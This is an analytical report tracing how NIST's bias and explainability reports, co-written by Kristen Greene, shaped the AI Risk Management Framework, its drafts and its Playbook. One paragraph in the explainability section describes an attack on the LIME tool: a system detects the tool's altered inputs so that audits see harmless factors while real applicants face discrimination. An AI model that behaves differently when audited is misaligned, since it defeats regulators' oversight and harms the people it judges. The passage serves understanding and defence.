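# How two NIST reports co-written by Kristen Greene, on AI bias and explainability, fed into the AI Risk Management Framework

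## The two reports, Greene's part in them and the framework they preceded

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organizations that design, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in January 2023. Its account of trustworthy AI cites two earlier NIST reports, one about explaining what AI systems do and one about bias. Kristen Greene, a cognitive scientist at NIST, co-wrote both.

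NISTIR 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), sets out four properties that a system meant to be explainable should have. NIST SP 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), mainly argues that bias in AI comes from institutions and people as well as from data and algorithms.

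NIST is a measurement institute within the US Department of Commerce that develops test methods, reference data and technical guidelines. It does not regulate AI, and its AI guidance is voluntary. Schwartz and colleagues state in a footnote that their report creates no legal requirement and that following it gives nobody a legal defense. Such a report has an effect only if somebody uses it, and one place to look for that use is NIST's own later work.

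### Greene and the author lists

Greene's field is human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their use of technology. According to NIST's *Human-Centered Technologies Group Staff* page, she has a doctorate in cognitive psychology from Rice University, previously worked in a usability laboratory at NASA's Johnson Space Center, and does research for NIST's public safety communications and cybersecurity programs. In *From Brain to Bytes*, a talk on human-centered AI, Greene argued for a socio-technical approach, which she described as "understanding humans and technology together in context". She also works on NIST's AI and voting programs and leads its Visualization and Usability Group, according to the biography accompanying the talk. Her later publications at NIST include a 2024 study of how experts and the general public perceive AI.

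Greene is the fifth of seven authors on the explainability report, whose lead author is P. Jonathon Phillips, an electronic engineer known for his work on face recognition. She is the third of six on the bias report, whose lead author is Reva Schwartz, who was NIST's principal investigator for AI bias.

NIST first released both reports as drafts for public comment, and neither draft lists Greene as an author. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020), came out in August 2020 with five authors, and Greene and the mathematician Amy Yates joined them for the final text. *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, by Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021), had four authors, and only Schwartz was still on the author list when the final report came out nine months later.

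| Version | Authors, in order |
|---|---|
| Explainability draft, August 2020 | Phillips, Hahn, Fontana, Broniatowski, Przybocki |
| Explainability report, September 2021 | Phillips, Hahn, Fontana, Yates, Greene, Broniatowski, Przybocki |
| Bias draft, June 2021 | Schwartz, Down, Jonas, Tabassi |
| Bias report, March 2022 | Schwartz, Vassilev, Greene, Perine, Burt, Hall |

These lists limit what anyone can credit to Greene. The abstract of the 2020 explainability draft, published more than a year before her name appeared, already has the four principles, the five categories of explanation and the comparison with how well people explain their own decisions.

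Schwartz, Down and colleagues organized their draft of the bias report by three stages of an AI system's life: before design, during design and development, and in deployment. The final version is organized instead by three categories of bias. About ten of its pages deal with human factors, including a version of the human-centered design process adapted to AI. This is Greene's specialty, so she may have written those pages.

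Nothing on record shows which parts of the two reports Greene wrote. Neither report states who wrote what, and the acknowledgments in both thank only commenters, colleagues and reviewers. Hahn, the second author on explainability, who has a doctorate in cognition and neuroscience, writes on her personal website that her own contribution to that report focused on the human aspects. Greene's background as a cognitive scientist is therefore weak evidence that she wrote the parts about people in that report. Public statements don't identify Greene's part either. Phillips spoke for the explainability draft in NIST's announcement, and Schwartz spoke for the bias report in a NIST release. Schwartz and Apostol Vassilev also discussed the bias report with FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology.

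Any trace of the reports in the AI RMF therefore reflects the work of two teams, and the published documents don't show how much of that work Greene did.

### What the AI RMF contains

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of the defense authorization act for 2021. By then, according to TIME, a NIST team under Elham Tabassi had already started research on AI security and bias. Tabassi, an electrical engineer and chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, later led work on the framework, and NIST's catalogue lists version 1.0 (2023) under her name. She also wrote the bias draft with three co-authors.

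Part 1 of the AI RMF explains what NIST means by risk and by trustworthiness. It has a list of seven trustworthiness characteristics. A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant for, and goes on doing it
- safe: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- secure and resilient: it keeps intruders out and can withstand unexpected events
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with it can find out about it, and somebody answers for its results
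- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached a decision, and why
- privacy-enhanced: its design protects people's anonymity and their control over information about them
- fair, with harmful bias managed: the organization behind it deals with discrimination and other harmful bias

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict, so an organization may have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose output people can interpret. The explainability report relates most directly to "explainable and interpretable", and the bias report to "fair, with harmful bias managed".

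Part 2 is the Core, a list of outcomes under four functions. Govern covers an organization's policies, roles and culture. Map covers a system's context, meaning what it is for, where people will use it and whom it may affect. Under Measure, the organization analyzes and tracks the risks it has found, and under Manage it decides which of them to act on and how. Each function divides into categories, and each category into numbered subcategories. The outcome in GOVERN 1.6, for example, is that an organization has a way to inventory its AI systems. NIST does not expect everyone to work through the whole list, and a small organization may pick only the categories it has resources for.

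The Playbook, the online companion to the Core, lists suggested actions and references for each subcategory, so older reports can also be cited there. NIST stresses that users may follow as many or as few of the suggestions as they like and that the Playbook is not a checklist.

Neither report accounts for this architecture. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) already has the four functions and compares the overall structure to that of NIST's existing cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. It does not mention either report. If the reports shaped the AI RMF, they shaped its content, meaning the descriptions of the characteristics, the wording of particular subcategories and the advice in the Playbook.

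### The order of events

NIST began collecting material for the framework in July 2021 with a public request for information. In October it circulated a short discussion paper, *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), which sorted the characteristics of trustworthy AI into technical attributes, socio-technical attributes and guiding principles. NIST published a concept paper in December, followed by two full drafts and version 1.0, which it is now revising.

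| Date | The two reports | The AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Explainability draft | |
| June 2021 | Bias draft | |
| 29 July 2021 | | Request for information |
| September 2021 | Explainability report | |
| 15 October 2021 | | Draft taxonomy of AI risk |
| 13 December 2021 | | Concept paper |
| 15 March 2022 | Bias report | |
| 17 March 2022 | | First draft |
| 18 August 2022 | | Second draft and first Playbook |
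| 26 January 2023 | | Version 1.0 |

NIST finished the explainability report before it drafted the AI RMF, while it was still asking the public questions about the framework. The report was therefore available to the framework's drafters from the start.

The bias report is a harder case, because it came out two days before the first draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). Two days is too short to write a draft of that size, so its writers had either seen the bias report in manuscript or were drawing on the same discussions as Schwartz and her co-authors. NIST announced the two documents in one bulletin and set aside the third day of its workshop that month for harmful bias. In June 2021, Schwartz and her co-authors had placed their draft of the bias report in a series of documents "in the pursuit of a framework". By March 2022 the series had a name, and they presented the report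 as one of the documents related to the AI RMF.

NIST released the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* in August 2022, after a round of public comments. The first Playbook came with it and covered only two of the framework's four functions, a NIST spokesperson told FedScoop.

### Three grades of evidence

The strongest evidence that the two reports fed into the AI RMF is that it cites both by name. Its section on explainability and interpretability refers readers to *Four Principles* and to a psychology report by David Broniatowski. Its section on fairness refers them to the bias report for more about bias and its three categories.

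Matching wording is the middle grade of evidence: a phrase or definition from one of the reports appears in the framework without credit. An unusual phrase that appears in the report and in nothing earlier is good evidence, but a stock sentence is almost none, and NIST has many of them. Both reports, for instance, have a passage on the characteristics that NIST has identified, "working with the AI community", to cultivate trust in AI.

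The weakest grade of evidence is a shared idea in different words. Schwartz and colleagues write that no AI system can reach zero risk of bias, and the AI RMF warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. But Tabassi told TIME that people who build models "always say zero error doesn't exist", so the idea is common enough that it could have reached the framework from almost anywhere.

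A citation does not prove that a report led to the passage around it. Both citations are in parentheses, one opening with "See" and the other with "For more information", and a writer can add such a pointer to a finished paragraph. The section that cites the explainability report attributes people's sense of risk to "a lack of ability to make sense of, or contextualize", what a system produces. The same words are in the October 2021 taxonomy, one of the framework's own preparatory papers, so at least part of the section goes back to that paper.

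A bigger difficulty in tracing influence is that NIST was writing all of these documents at about the same time, with some of the same people. Tabassi worked on both the bias draft and the framework. Phillips and colleagues thank Schwartz for her comments on the explainability report. The taxonomy cites Schwartz's work on bias but came out five months before the final bias report, so NIST was presumably relying on the June 2021 draft, which does not have Greene's name on it. Tabassi also told TIME that her program had put all of its research efforts toward the AI RMF. A report and the framework could therefore agree because the report came first, because both grew out of the same meetings, or because plans for the framework had already influenced the report. NIST also gathered outside views throughout, from three workshops and public comments on the concept paper and both drafts.

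Comparing successive versions of the framework helps to separate these possibilities. If a passage is missing from one draft but appears in the next in the words of a report published between the two drafts or shortly before them, the report is a likely source, though a commenter who had read it could have supplied the wording. If the passage was in NIST's papers before the report came out, the report is a much less likely source. This check is of little use for tracing the bias report's influence on the first draft of March 2022, because only two days separate them. It works better for the changes NIST made between that draft and January 2023.

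## From the bias report to "fair, with harmful bias managed"

Efforts to reduce bias in AI usually start with data and algorithms. The Gender Shades project, for example, found that face recognition systems did poorly on combinations of gender and skin type that their training data lacked. Engineers can add photographs and retrain the system. The bias report supports such work but treats it as a partial remedy. Schwartz and her co-authors argue that institutions often favored some groups long before anyone collected the data, and that people then decide what a system is for, how to build it and how far to trust its output. They illustrate this with an iceberg, with bias in data and algorithms at the tip and human and systemic bias under the water.

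### The three categories of bias

The report sorts bias by where it comes from:

- Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, which favor some groups and disadvantage others. Nobody has to intend it, since people may simply be following existing rules. Infrastructure that people with disabilities can't use is one example.
- Statistical and computational bias is systematic error in data or algorithms, often because a sample does not represent the population.
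- Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking, such as giving more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe.

A single product can have all three. Suppose a company builds a tool to score job applicants and trains it on the records of people it has hired. The tool can't measure suitability directly, so its developers need stand-ins. In the June 2021 draft of the bias report, Schwartz and colleagues list several that a hiring algorithm might use: previous pay, education, time in earlier jobs, participation in certain sports and distance from the workplace.

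Several of these stand-ins carry systemic bias. If earlier employers underpaid women, a score based on previous pay puts those women at a disadvantage again. Distance from the workplace can count against everyone in a neighborhood, including one where a minority lives because of past segregation. Deleting race and sex from the records does not solve this, because an algorithm can infer them from other information. Schwartz and colleagues give browsing history as an example.

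The tool also has a statistical problem. Its records cover only people the company hired, and if few of them were over fifty, the tool has little basis for scoring older applicants.

Human bias enters when a recruiter reads the score. A busy recruiter may see a low score and stop reading the application. This is automation complacency, the tendency to leave a decision to the machine without meaning to. A recruiter who already disliked the applicant may justify a rejection by citing the score, because it looks objective.

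The company could improve its sample by adding records of older workers. But previous pay would still reflect the old pay gap, and the recruiter would still stop reading. A company that tests only its data would miss both problems.

### Datasets, testing and human factors

Schwartz and her co-authors group their guidance around three areas that organizations find difficult. One is datasets, because developers tend to use whatever data they can easily get. An online questionnaire, for instance, reaches only people who are online. The report advises asking whether a dataset suits the purpose, who is missing from it and what social conditions produced it. Balancing the numbers is not enough, because a dataset can represent the world accurately and still contain the results of past discrimination.

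In testing and evaluation, developers often lack a right answer to test against. The June 2021 draft describes GRADE, an algorithm that a university used to assess applicants for doctoral study. Nobody had an independent measure of a good applicant, so the developers trained it on earlier admissions decisions. Schwartz and colleagues explain that the model learned what admissions officers had decided instead of how good the applicants were. A high accuracy score would have shown only that it copied the officers' decisions well.

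Part of the final report's guidance is technical. Developers can correct for bias in the data before training, in the training procedure or in the output afterward, and they can choose among many mathematical measures of fairness. The choice depends on the setting, so the report also recommends testing systems in the conditions where people will use them.

Human factors are the third area. Organizations often have a person check a system's output, but that person has biases too and may defer to the system. The report therefore recommends impact assessments, in which an organization works out in advance whom a system could harm, and consultation with the people affected. It also recommends human-centered design, which starts from the users and their surroundings and revises the system as they try it out. Its governance advice includes monitoring, clear accountability and "effective challenge",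 which encourages staff to question one another's modeling decisions.

### What changed after the June 2021 draft

The draft already contained the elements of the three categories in a sentence that mentions statistical biases together with "the many human cognitive and societal biases" in data, modeling and decisions.

At that point, however, Schwartz and colleagues thought it might be too narrow to classify bias by type, such as statistical or cognitive, or by industry, as existing work tended to do, because bias depends so much on context. They proposed looking at the stages of a system's life instead. The draft was based on a review of 313 articles, books and other publications, a workshop and discussions with experts. It defined individual biases in an alphabetical glossary.

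The switch from stages to categories after the June 2021 draft helps show which version influenced the AI RMF. A framework built on the draft would probably have described bias stage by stage. The AI RMF describes it by category, so its writers drew on the final report or on the work that led to it.

### The fairness characteristic, draft by draft

NIST used the categories in all three versions of the framework, but it changed where they belonged and what it called them.

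| Version | Place of bias and fairness | Name for bias in people's thinking |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | "Managing bias" is a socio-technical characteristic; fairness is a separate guiding principle | Human |
| August 2022 | One characteristic, "Fair – and Bias Is Managed" | Human |
| January 2023 | One characteristic, "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed" | Human-cognitive |

In the March draft, the passage on managing bias cited the bias report. In a separate, more philosophical passage on fairness, NIST noted that ideas of fairness differ among cultures, and that a system can satisfy statistical measures of fairness and still do harm simply by existing. NIST also treated the absence of harmful bias as necessary for fairness, which may be why it put the two together in August.

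The merger made the bias report more prominent in the framework's discussion of fairness. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which reproduces the final text, has three paragraphs under the heading. Only the first is mainly about fairness. The second defines the three categories of bias, and the third discusses bias in general and refers readers to the bias report.

The wording is also close. According to the framework, human-cognitive bias concerns how people perceive a system's information when they make a decision or "fill in missing information", and the bias report's definition has nearly the same phrase. The report also says that statistical and computational bias can occur "in the absence of prejudice, partiality, or discriminatory intent". NIST broadened this claim in the framework by applying the same words to all three categories. A phrase this specific is good evidence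 of borrowing, and together with the citation it makes a strong case that the three categories came from the bias report.

The edits between August 2022 and January 2023 are smaller. NIST added "harmful" to the heading, which makes sense because bias in the statistical sense is any systematic deviation from the truth, and some of it is harmless. The change returned to language NIST had used before either framework draft. Its June 2021 list of trustworthy characteristics, which Schwartz and colleagues quote in their draft, ended with the condition that "harmful biases are mitigated".

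The change from "human" to "human-cognitive" also makes sense, since people also cause systemic and computational bias. The new term's origin is harder to establish. "Human cognitive" appeared in the June 2021 draft of the bias report, but it is also a category in a technical report on AI bias that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in November 2021. NIST could have taken the term from either, or from a commenter.

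NIST deleted one useful warning from the August draft, that being aware of human bias does not assure control over it. The bias report makes the same point, explaining that mental shortcuts work without people noticing, so knowing about them is not enough to stop them. In the final text, NIST still describes human-cognitive biases as "omnipresent" in decisions about AI, but a manager who reads only the framework could conclude that a training course on unconscious bias would deal with the problem.

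NIST also softened its claim about how fast AI can spread harm. In June 2021, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that decisions based on automated technology can "amplify and accelerate existing social inequities", although they added that the effect might be only on how people perceive inequity. They also described a public belief that automated bias does harm faster and more widely than human bias alone. The framework's drafts made a firm claim about speed and scale, but in the final text NIST wrote that AI systems "can potentially increase the speed and scale of biases", adding "potentially" to a claim already qualified by "can".

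The final framework does not explain any of these edits. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other organizations commented on the drafts, so some changes may have started with commenters. The reasons suggested here for "harmful" and "human-cognitive" are inferences from the wording.

### The report in the Playbook

Fairness has its own subcategory in the Core, MEASURE 2.11, under which organizations should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The Playbook's entry for it, in NIST's *Measure*, repeats the framework's definitions of the three categories of bias almost word for word. The entry lists the bias report among 31 references, without marking it as more important than the others.

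The entry then suggests 24 actions. Sorted by the kind of bias each mainly addresses, they are very uneven:

| Kind of bias | Actions | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Computational and statistical | 15 | Measuring differences between groups, setting limits for them, adjusting data and models |
| Systemic | 3 | Checking that people with disabilities can use the system, taking systemic bias into account in what a model optimizes, correcting for past unfair decisions |
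| Human-cognitive | 3 | Using human-centered design, looking for biases such as confirmation bias in the team's work, checking how the system presents its output |
| No single category | 3 | Assessing impacts, identifying affected groups, bringing in diverse staff and outsiders |

Another reader might put a few actions in different rows, but computational and statistical bias would still have the most actions. The first action has a long list of steps for identifying and quantifying harms to different groups. Some of the computational actions also cover systemic bias, such as the advice to look for it in images and text.

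This nearly reverses the iceberg's proportions. Schwartz and her co-authors wrote their report to draw attention away from a narrow focus on data and algorithms, but most of the advice under their categories is about data and algorithms. This is partly because MEASURE is the function for measurement, and a difference in error rates is easier to measure than an institution's habits. The advice also reflects what researchers had to offer, since the literature on fairness metrics is large. An organization that picked actions from this list at random would mostly be working on data and algorithms, the tip of the iceberg.

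The three human-cognitive actions are closest to Greene's field. In one of them, NIST advises organizations to work with human factors experts on biases in how a system presents its output to users. The bias report is a plausible source for this advice, but NIST does not link individual actions to specific references.

Elsewhere in the Playbook, NIST cites the bias report twice, which makes three citations in all:

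| Function | Citations | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 0 | |
| Map | 1 | MAP 2.3, on datasets, testing and scientific integrity |
| Measure | 1 | MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias |
| Manage | 1 | MANAGE 2.2, on keeping deployed systems valuable |

The citation under MAP 2.3 is the most informative. NIST's *Map* lists the report under a heading about datasets and testing, two of the report's three challenge areas. It suggests finding ways to manage systemic, computational and human-cognitive sources of bias. It also warns that teams may choose datasets for "accessibility and availability" rather than suitability. Schwartz and colleagues had made the same contrast in their June 2021 draft, between data that is "available or accessible" and data that is suitable. The Playbook entry and the draft also share an example, the attempt to turn "criminality" into something a computer can measure.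 The link to the bias report is strong, but the passage goes back to the draft, which was written before Greene was an author.

The citation under MANAGE 2.2 is less significant. NIST's *Manage* lists the report alone under a heading on managing bias, and the next heading lists 14 papers on testing for bias and correcting it. The suggested actions for MANAGE 2.2 do not mention bias, so a reader would find the report there only by going through a long bibliography.

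### Material with other sources

Some of the material on bias in the framework and Playbook did not come from the report, or could have come from elsewhere. The clearest case is the framework's statement that a system can still be unfair after its harmful biases have been mitigated. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities can't use. It adds that such a system may also worsen "existing disparities or systemic biases".

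That passage fits badly with the bias report. Schwartz and her co-authors count inaccessible infrastructure as systemic bias, so in their terms nobody has mitigated the bias in such a system. NIST seems to use "bias" in the narrow sense of unbalanced predictions, then rejects that sense in the next paragraph. The passage probably comes from the separate passage on fairness in the March 2022 draft, which already distinguished passing a statistical test from being harmless. When NIST merged the two characteristics, it apparently kept both ideas of bias.

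MEASURE 2.11 has a similar mismatch. It suggests that organizations document, among other things, whether they have dealt with "statistical, contextual, and historical" bias in their data, but these are not the report's three categories. NIST lists several outside resources beside the suggested questions, including an AI accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office, so the wording may come from one of them.

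NIST's *Govern* shows why shared ideas are weak evidence of influence. It recommends effective challenge and suggests policies to counter groupthink and confirmation bias, all of which would fit in the bias report. But for effective challenge, it cites the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing model risk at banks. Banks had the practice long before NIST wrote about AI bias, so both documents could have taken it from them.

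The Playbook also cites other work by some of the bias report's authors. The entry that cites the Federal Reserve guidance also cites a book on responsible machine learning co-written by Patrick Hall, the report's last author. The advice on responding to unexpected risks cites an article on AI failures by Hall and Andrew Burt, another of the report's authors. Where the Playbook recommends human-centered design as a way to gather feedback from outsiders, it cites an ISO standard on designing interactive systems.

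## From the explainability report to "explainable and interpretable"

The bias report's three categories appear in the AI RMF under almost the same names. NIST cites the explainability report in the framework's section on explainability and interpretability, but most of that section's distinctive wording comes from the psychology report, which Greene did not write.

### The four principles and a refused loan

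Phillips and colleagues wrote their principles for systems that have to explain themselves, and they accept that some systems don't. They define an explanation broadly, as evidence, support or reasoning about a system's output or the process behind it. One of their examples of an output is the decision to approve or deny a loan. Suppose that a bank's system refuses an applicant:

- Explanation: the system has to supply some reason. A line in the refusal letter, such as "your debts are too high for your income", is enough. This principle sets no standard of quality, so the line counts even if it is false or baffling.
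- Meaningful: the people who receive the explanation have to understand it. Most applicants can follow the line about debts. A table of the model's coefficients would mean little to them, though the system's developers might prefer it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation has to reflect how the system really reached its output. If the model marked the applicant down mainly for changing jobs, the line about debts is false, however clear it is. Whether the refusal was correct is a separate matter, since a bank can turn down a bad risk and still give the wrong reason.
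- Knowledge limits: the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. If the bank built it for people with salaries, it should decline to score a farmer who is paid once a year. It should also decline when an ordinary application leaves it too uncertain.

The first and third principles are already law for US lenders. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the rule that creditors must disclose their main reasons for a refusal and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

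### Clear explanations and accurate ones

The line about debts could be both clear and true, but the two goals often conflict, mostly over how much detail to include. A full account of how a model combined hundreds of variables would be accurate but nearly useless to the applicant, while a one-line reason would omit most of the process. Phillips and colleagues compare this to a neuroscience professor who describes the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and a friend. They therefore want accuracy measures to account for how much detail an audience needs.

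Counterfactual explanations show what a short explanation can omit. Each one identifies a change that would have reversed a decision, such as a bank applicant paying off $4,000 of debt. The applicant can act on it, and the bank reveals little about its model. But several very different changes might have worked, and the explanation often gives only one, so the applicant might never learn that another year in the same job would have been enough.

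A clear explanation can also be deliberately false. LIME, a widely used tool, explains a single decision by altering the input slightly, running the model on each altered version and fitting a simpler model to the results. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack on this method. A dishonest lender could build a system that discriminates against real applicants but detects LIME's altered applications and judges those by harmless factors. LIME would then report the harmless factors, and a regulator who checked only whether the explanation made sense would miss the discrimination.

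### How well people explain their own decisions

Phillips and colleagues reviewed psychological research on how people explain their own judgments and concluded that people meet the four principles only to a limited extent. A human loan officer might therefore not explain a decision any better than an AI system.

People can usually give a reason for their judgments, but putting a judgment into words can make it worse, especially for experts whose skill has become automatic. Listeners may also not understand the reason. One body of research on juries found that most types of explanation from forensic scientists were misleading or easy to misunderstand.

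People's explanations of their own decisions are particularly weak on accuracy. In studies of "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. People also misreport which facial features they use to identify someone. They do somewhat better on knowledge limits. They are poor at estimating their ability relative to others, but their confidence in a particular decision predicts better than chance whether it is right.

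This was a literature review, with evidence from juries, face recognition, lie detection and other settings. Phillips and colleagues did not test people and AI systems on the same task, so the review does not show that either explains itself better. They offer it as a baseline and note that people disagree about whether machines should meet a higher standard than humans. NIST did not use the comparison in the framework's section on explainability.

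### What changed after the 2020 draft

NIST released the August 2020 draft to start a conversation about what people should expect from decision-making machines. The final report kept the four principles and the comparison with people, but replaced the draft's five categories of explanation with a description of each explanation's purpose and style. Style covers how detailed the explanation is, how far the user can question the system and what format the explanation takes. The final abstract still mentions five categories, apparently because nobody updated it.

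The final report also includes material newer than the draft. It cites the psychology report, which came out in April 2021. The final report's section on risk mentions the need for an AI risk management framework and NIST's July 2021 request for information. Phillips and colleagues therefore knew the framework was coming when they finished their report.

That section also covers the risks of each principle. For example, explanations can reveal trade secrets, particularly if someone collects many and pieces them together. An inaccurate explanation can mislead a person who relies on the system, such as an examiner comparing two faces.

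### How NIST drafted the characteristic

| Version | Explainability and interpretability | Reports cited there |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 taxonomy | Separate | 2020 explainability draft, psychology report |
| March 2022 draft | Separate | None |
| August 2022 draft | Joined | Explainability report, psychology report |
| January 2023 final text | Joined | Explainability report, psychology report |

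NIST's taxonomy cited the explainability draft for the idea that explainability means describing how a model generates its predictions. Phillips and colleagues had published their final version about two weeks earlier, so the taxonomy probably relied on an older copy, which didn't have Greene's name on it.

The taxonomy names no authors, but Broniatowski wrote or co-wrote six of the 17 works in its reference list, including a paper on whether seating affects votes on drug advisory committees. He may well have helped write the taxonomy. He also co-wrote the explainability report, so his ideas could have reached the framework without anyone consulting either report.

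In March 2022, NIST dropped the citations but added detail. It warned that risks could come from "a lack of fidelity or consistency" in methods of explanation. Fidelity is the usual technical term for what Phillips and colleagues call explanation accuracy, the third principle in their explainability report. In August, NIST merged the two characteristics, shortened the text and cut that warning. The August draft was the first framework draft to cite the explainability report, but it no longer covered the third principle.

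### The psychology report's share of the wording

Broniatowski argues that explaining an output and interpreting it are different mental processes. An explanation describes in detail how the output came about, while an interpretation gives the gist a person needs to make a decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

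NIST's definitions follow this closely:

| Term | Psychology report | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The ability to "accurately describe the mechanism, or implementation" behind an output | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" |
| Interpretability | Relating output to the system's "designed functional purpose" and to users' goals, values and preferences | The meaning of output "in the context of their designed functional purposes" |

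The unusual phrase "designed functional purpose" appears in the April 2021 psychology report and the framework's March 2022 draft, but Phillips and colleagues do not use it. Together with the later citation, this is strong evidence that the definitions came from Broniatowski's work. The framework's remark about people who can't make sense of an output also resembles his account of interpretation.

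NIST dropped the user's goals and values from his definitions, along with the word "accurately", which would have kept some of the third principle in the framework.

In the final text, NIST also says that transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it made a decision, and interpretability "why". The August draft doesn't have this passage, but it has two of the three parts. It recommends describing how models work to address a lack of explainability, and why a system made a particular prediction to address risks to interpretability. For the final text, NIST added transparency and put the three together. A commenter may have suggested this, but the drafts don't show who did.

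The psychology report is a less likely source for this distinction. Broniatowski connects explanation with "how", but he also writes of the explanation for "why a particular classification decision was made", which would count as interpretation in NIST's scheme. The scheme is also hard to apply. Irregular fuel flow is a good answer to why the light came on, yet Broniatowski treats it as the explanation. "Your debts are too high" could answer either how or why the bank refused the loan.

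In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) note that people still often conflate the two terms, and they set out to develop psychological measures of each.

### The four principles in the framework

| Principle | Section on explainability | Core | Suggested actions in MEASURE 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Describe how the system works and why it produced a result | MEASURE 2.9: explain the model | Build explainable models or add explanations afterward |
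| Meaningful | Fit descriptions to the user | MEASURE 2.9: interpret output in context | Test explanations with users and affected people |
| Explanation accuracy | Nothing | Nothing specific | Test whether explanations are accurate |
| Knowledge limits | Nothing | MEASURE 2.6: fail safely beyond them | Nothing specific |

The first principle is too general to trace, since any guidance on explainable AI would recommend explanations. The second closely matches NIST's advice that descriptions be "tailored to individual differences such as the user's role, knowledge, and skill level". Phillips and colleagues also tell developers to consider users' knowledge and role. But the taxonomy already mentioned skill levels, and the abstract of the psychology report uses the phrase "individual differences" and advises tailoring output to different users. NIST added "role" only in the final text. The word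 fits the explainability report better, but NIST uses it throughout the framework, so it is weak evidence of the report's influence.

The omission of explanation accuracy matters more, because a bank could follow the section's advice by giving every refused applicant a simple, well-written reason that had nothing to do with the model's decision.

"Knowledge limits" is the only principle whose name appears in the Core as a distinct term. The term is absent from the March draft, whose Map function called for information about the setting in which people would use a system and how they would use its output. In August, NIST rewrote this as MAP 2.2, which covers "the system's knowledge limits" and how people will use and oversee the output. The August draft also had a safety subcategory, which became MEASURE 2.6 in the final version, under which a system should fail safely if made to operate beyond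 its knowledge limits. The explainability report is the most likely source of the phrase, because the draft that added it to the Core was also the first to cite the report.

Its meaning changed in the framework. For Phillips and colleagues, the system itself detects that a case is beyond its limits and withholds an answer. Under MAP 2.2, people document the limits, and under MEASURE 2.6, they test what happens when the system exceeds them. In the loan example, Phillips and colleagues would have the system decline to score the farmer. Under MAP 2.2, the bank would note in its files that the system is only for people with salaries, and under MEASURE 2.6, staff would submit the farmer's application anyway as a test.

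The Playbook's advice for MEASURE 2.6 also draws on other work. Phillips and colleagues found little research on how to evaluate knowledge limits, so they had few methods to offer. NIST suggests stress tests and chaos engineering, in which engineers subject a system to extreme conditions to see how it responds. The entry's eight references include material from Netflix and IBM on chaos engineering but not the explainability report.

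A bank might never look at that entry, because it is mainly about physical and environmental harm. MEASURE 2.5, on validity and reliability, has more useful advice for a lender. There, NIST suggests monitoring whether a system is operating outside its defined limits and, if it is, alerting users or having a person review the result. This is close to what Phillips and colleagues had in mind, but NIST does not cite them there either.

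### The report in MEASURE 2.9

The Playbook does cite the explainability report under MEASURE 2.9, the subcategory on explaining models and interpreting their output. It is one of 15 references listed there, and the psychology report is another. Phillips and colleagues also cite at least eight of the other 14, including the papers on LIME and on the attack against it. NIST may have used their bibliography, but these are well-known papers that any specialist might have chosen.

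The entry repeats the framework's description of explainability, but its 11 suggested actions go further. In one, which covers both the second and third principles, NIST recommends asking users and affected people, before a system goes into use, whether its explanations are "accurate, clear, and understandable". NIST also warns that explanations "may not accurately summarize complex systems" and suggests testing their fidelity. The Playbook therefore gives advice on accuracy that is missing from the framework's own section.

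This doesn't show that the advice came from Phillips and colleagues. NIST uses "fidelity", which was common in the technical literature, instead of "explanation accuracy". Users are also poor judges of accuracy, since an applicant can tell whether a reason is clear but not whether the model used it. Phillips and colleagues describe technical tests of accuracy. In one, researchers delete the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important and measure how much the model's score changes. If the score barely changes, the explanation was probably wrong.

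For security, NIST also advises organizations to check whether explanations can resist manipulation and to protect their models against people who game the explanation process. The explainability report covers such attacks, but NIST also lists the original paper on fooling LIME.

NIST goes beyond the four principles by advising organizations to use inherently explainable models, such as decision trees and rule-based models, where they can. The principles don't include this preference, and a complex model can satisfy them if it has a separate explanation that is clear and accurate. NIST's advice is closer to the position of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one is as accurate. Phillips and colleagues report both her view and the opposing one, that interpretable models lose some accuracy, without choosing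 between them. NIST lists two of Rudin's papers in the entry, including one whose title states her argument.

Rudin's approach would remove much of the bank's conflict between giving clear explanations and giving accurate ones. If the bank scored applicants with a short list of rules, it could explain a refusal both clearly and accurately by showing the applicant the rules that led to it.

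## Later NIST guidance and outside judgments of the reports' effect

Both reports predate the AI RMF, which NIST published two months after the release of ChatGPT. Most of their examples come from lending, hiring and face recognition, where a system typically gives a score or a yes-or-no answer. NIST's next major guidance covered systems that generate text and images, and it cites the bias report but not the explainability report.

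### The Generative AI Profile

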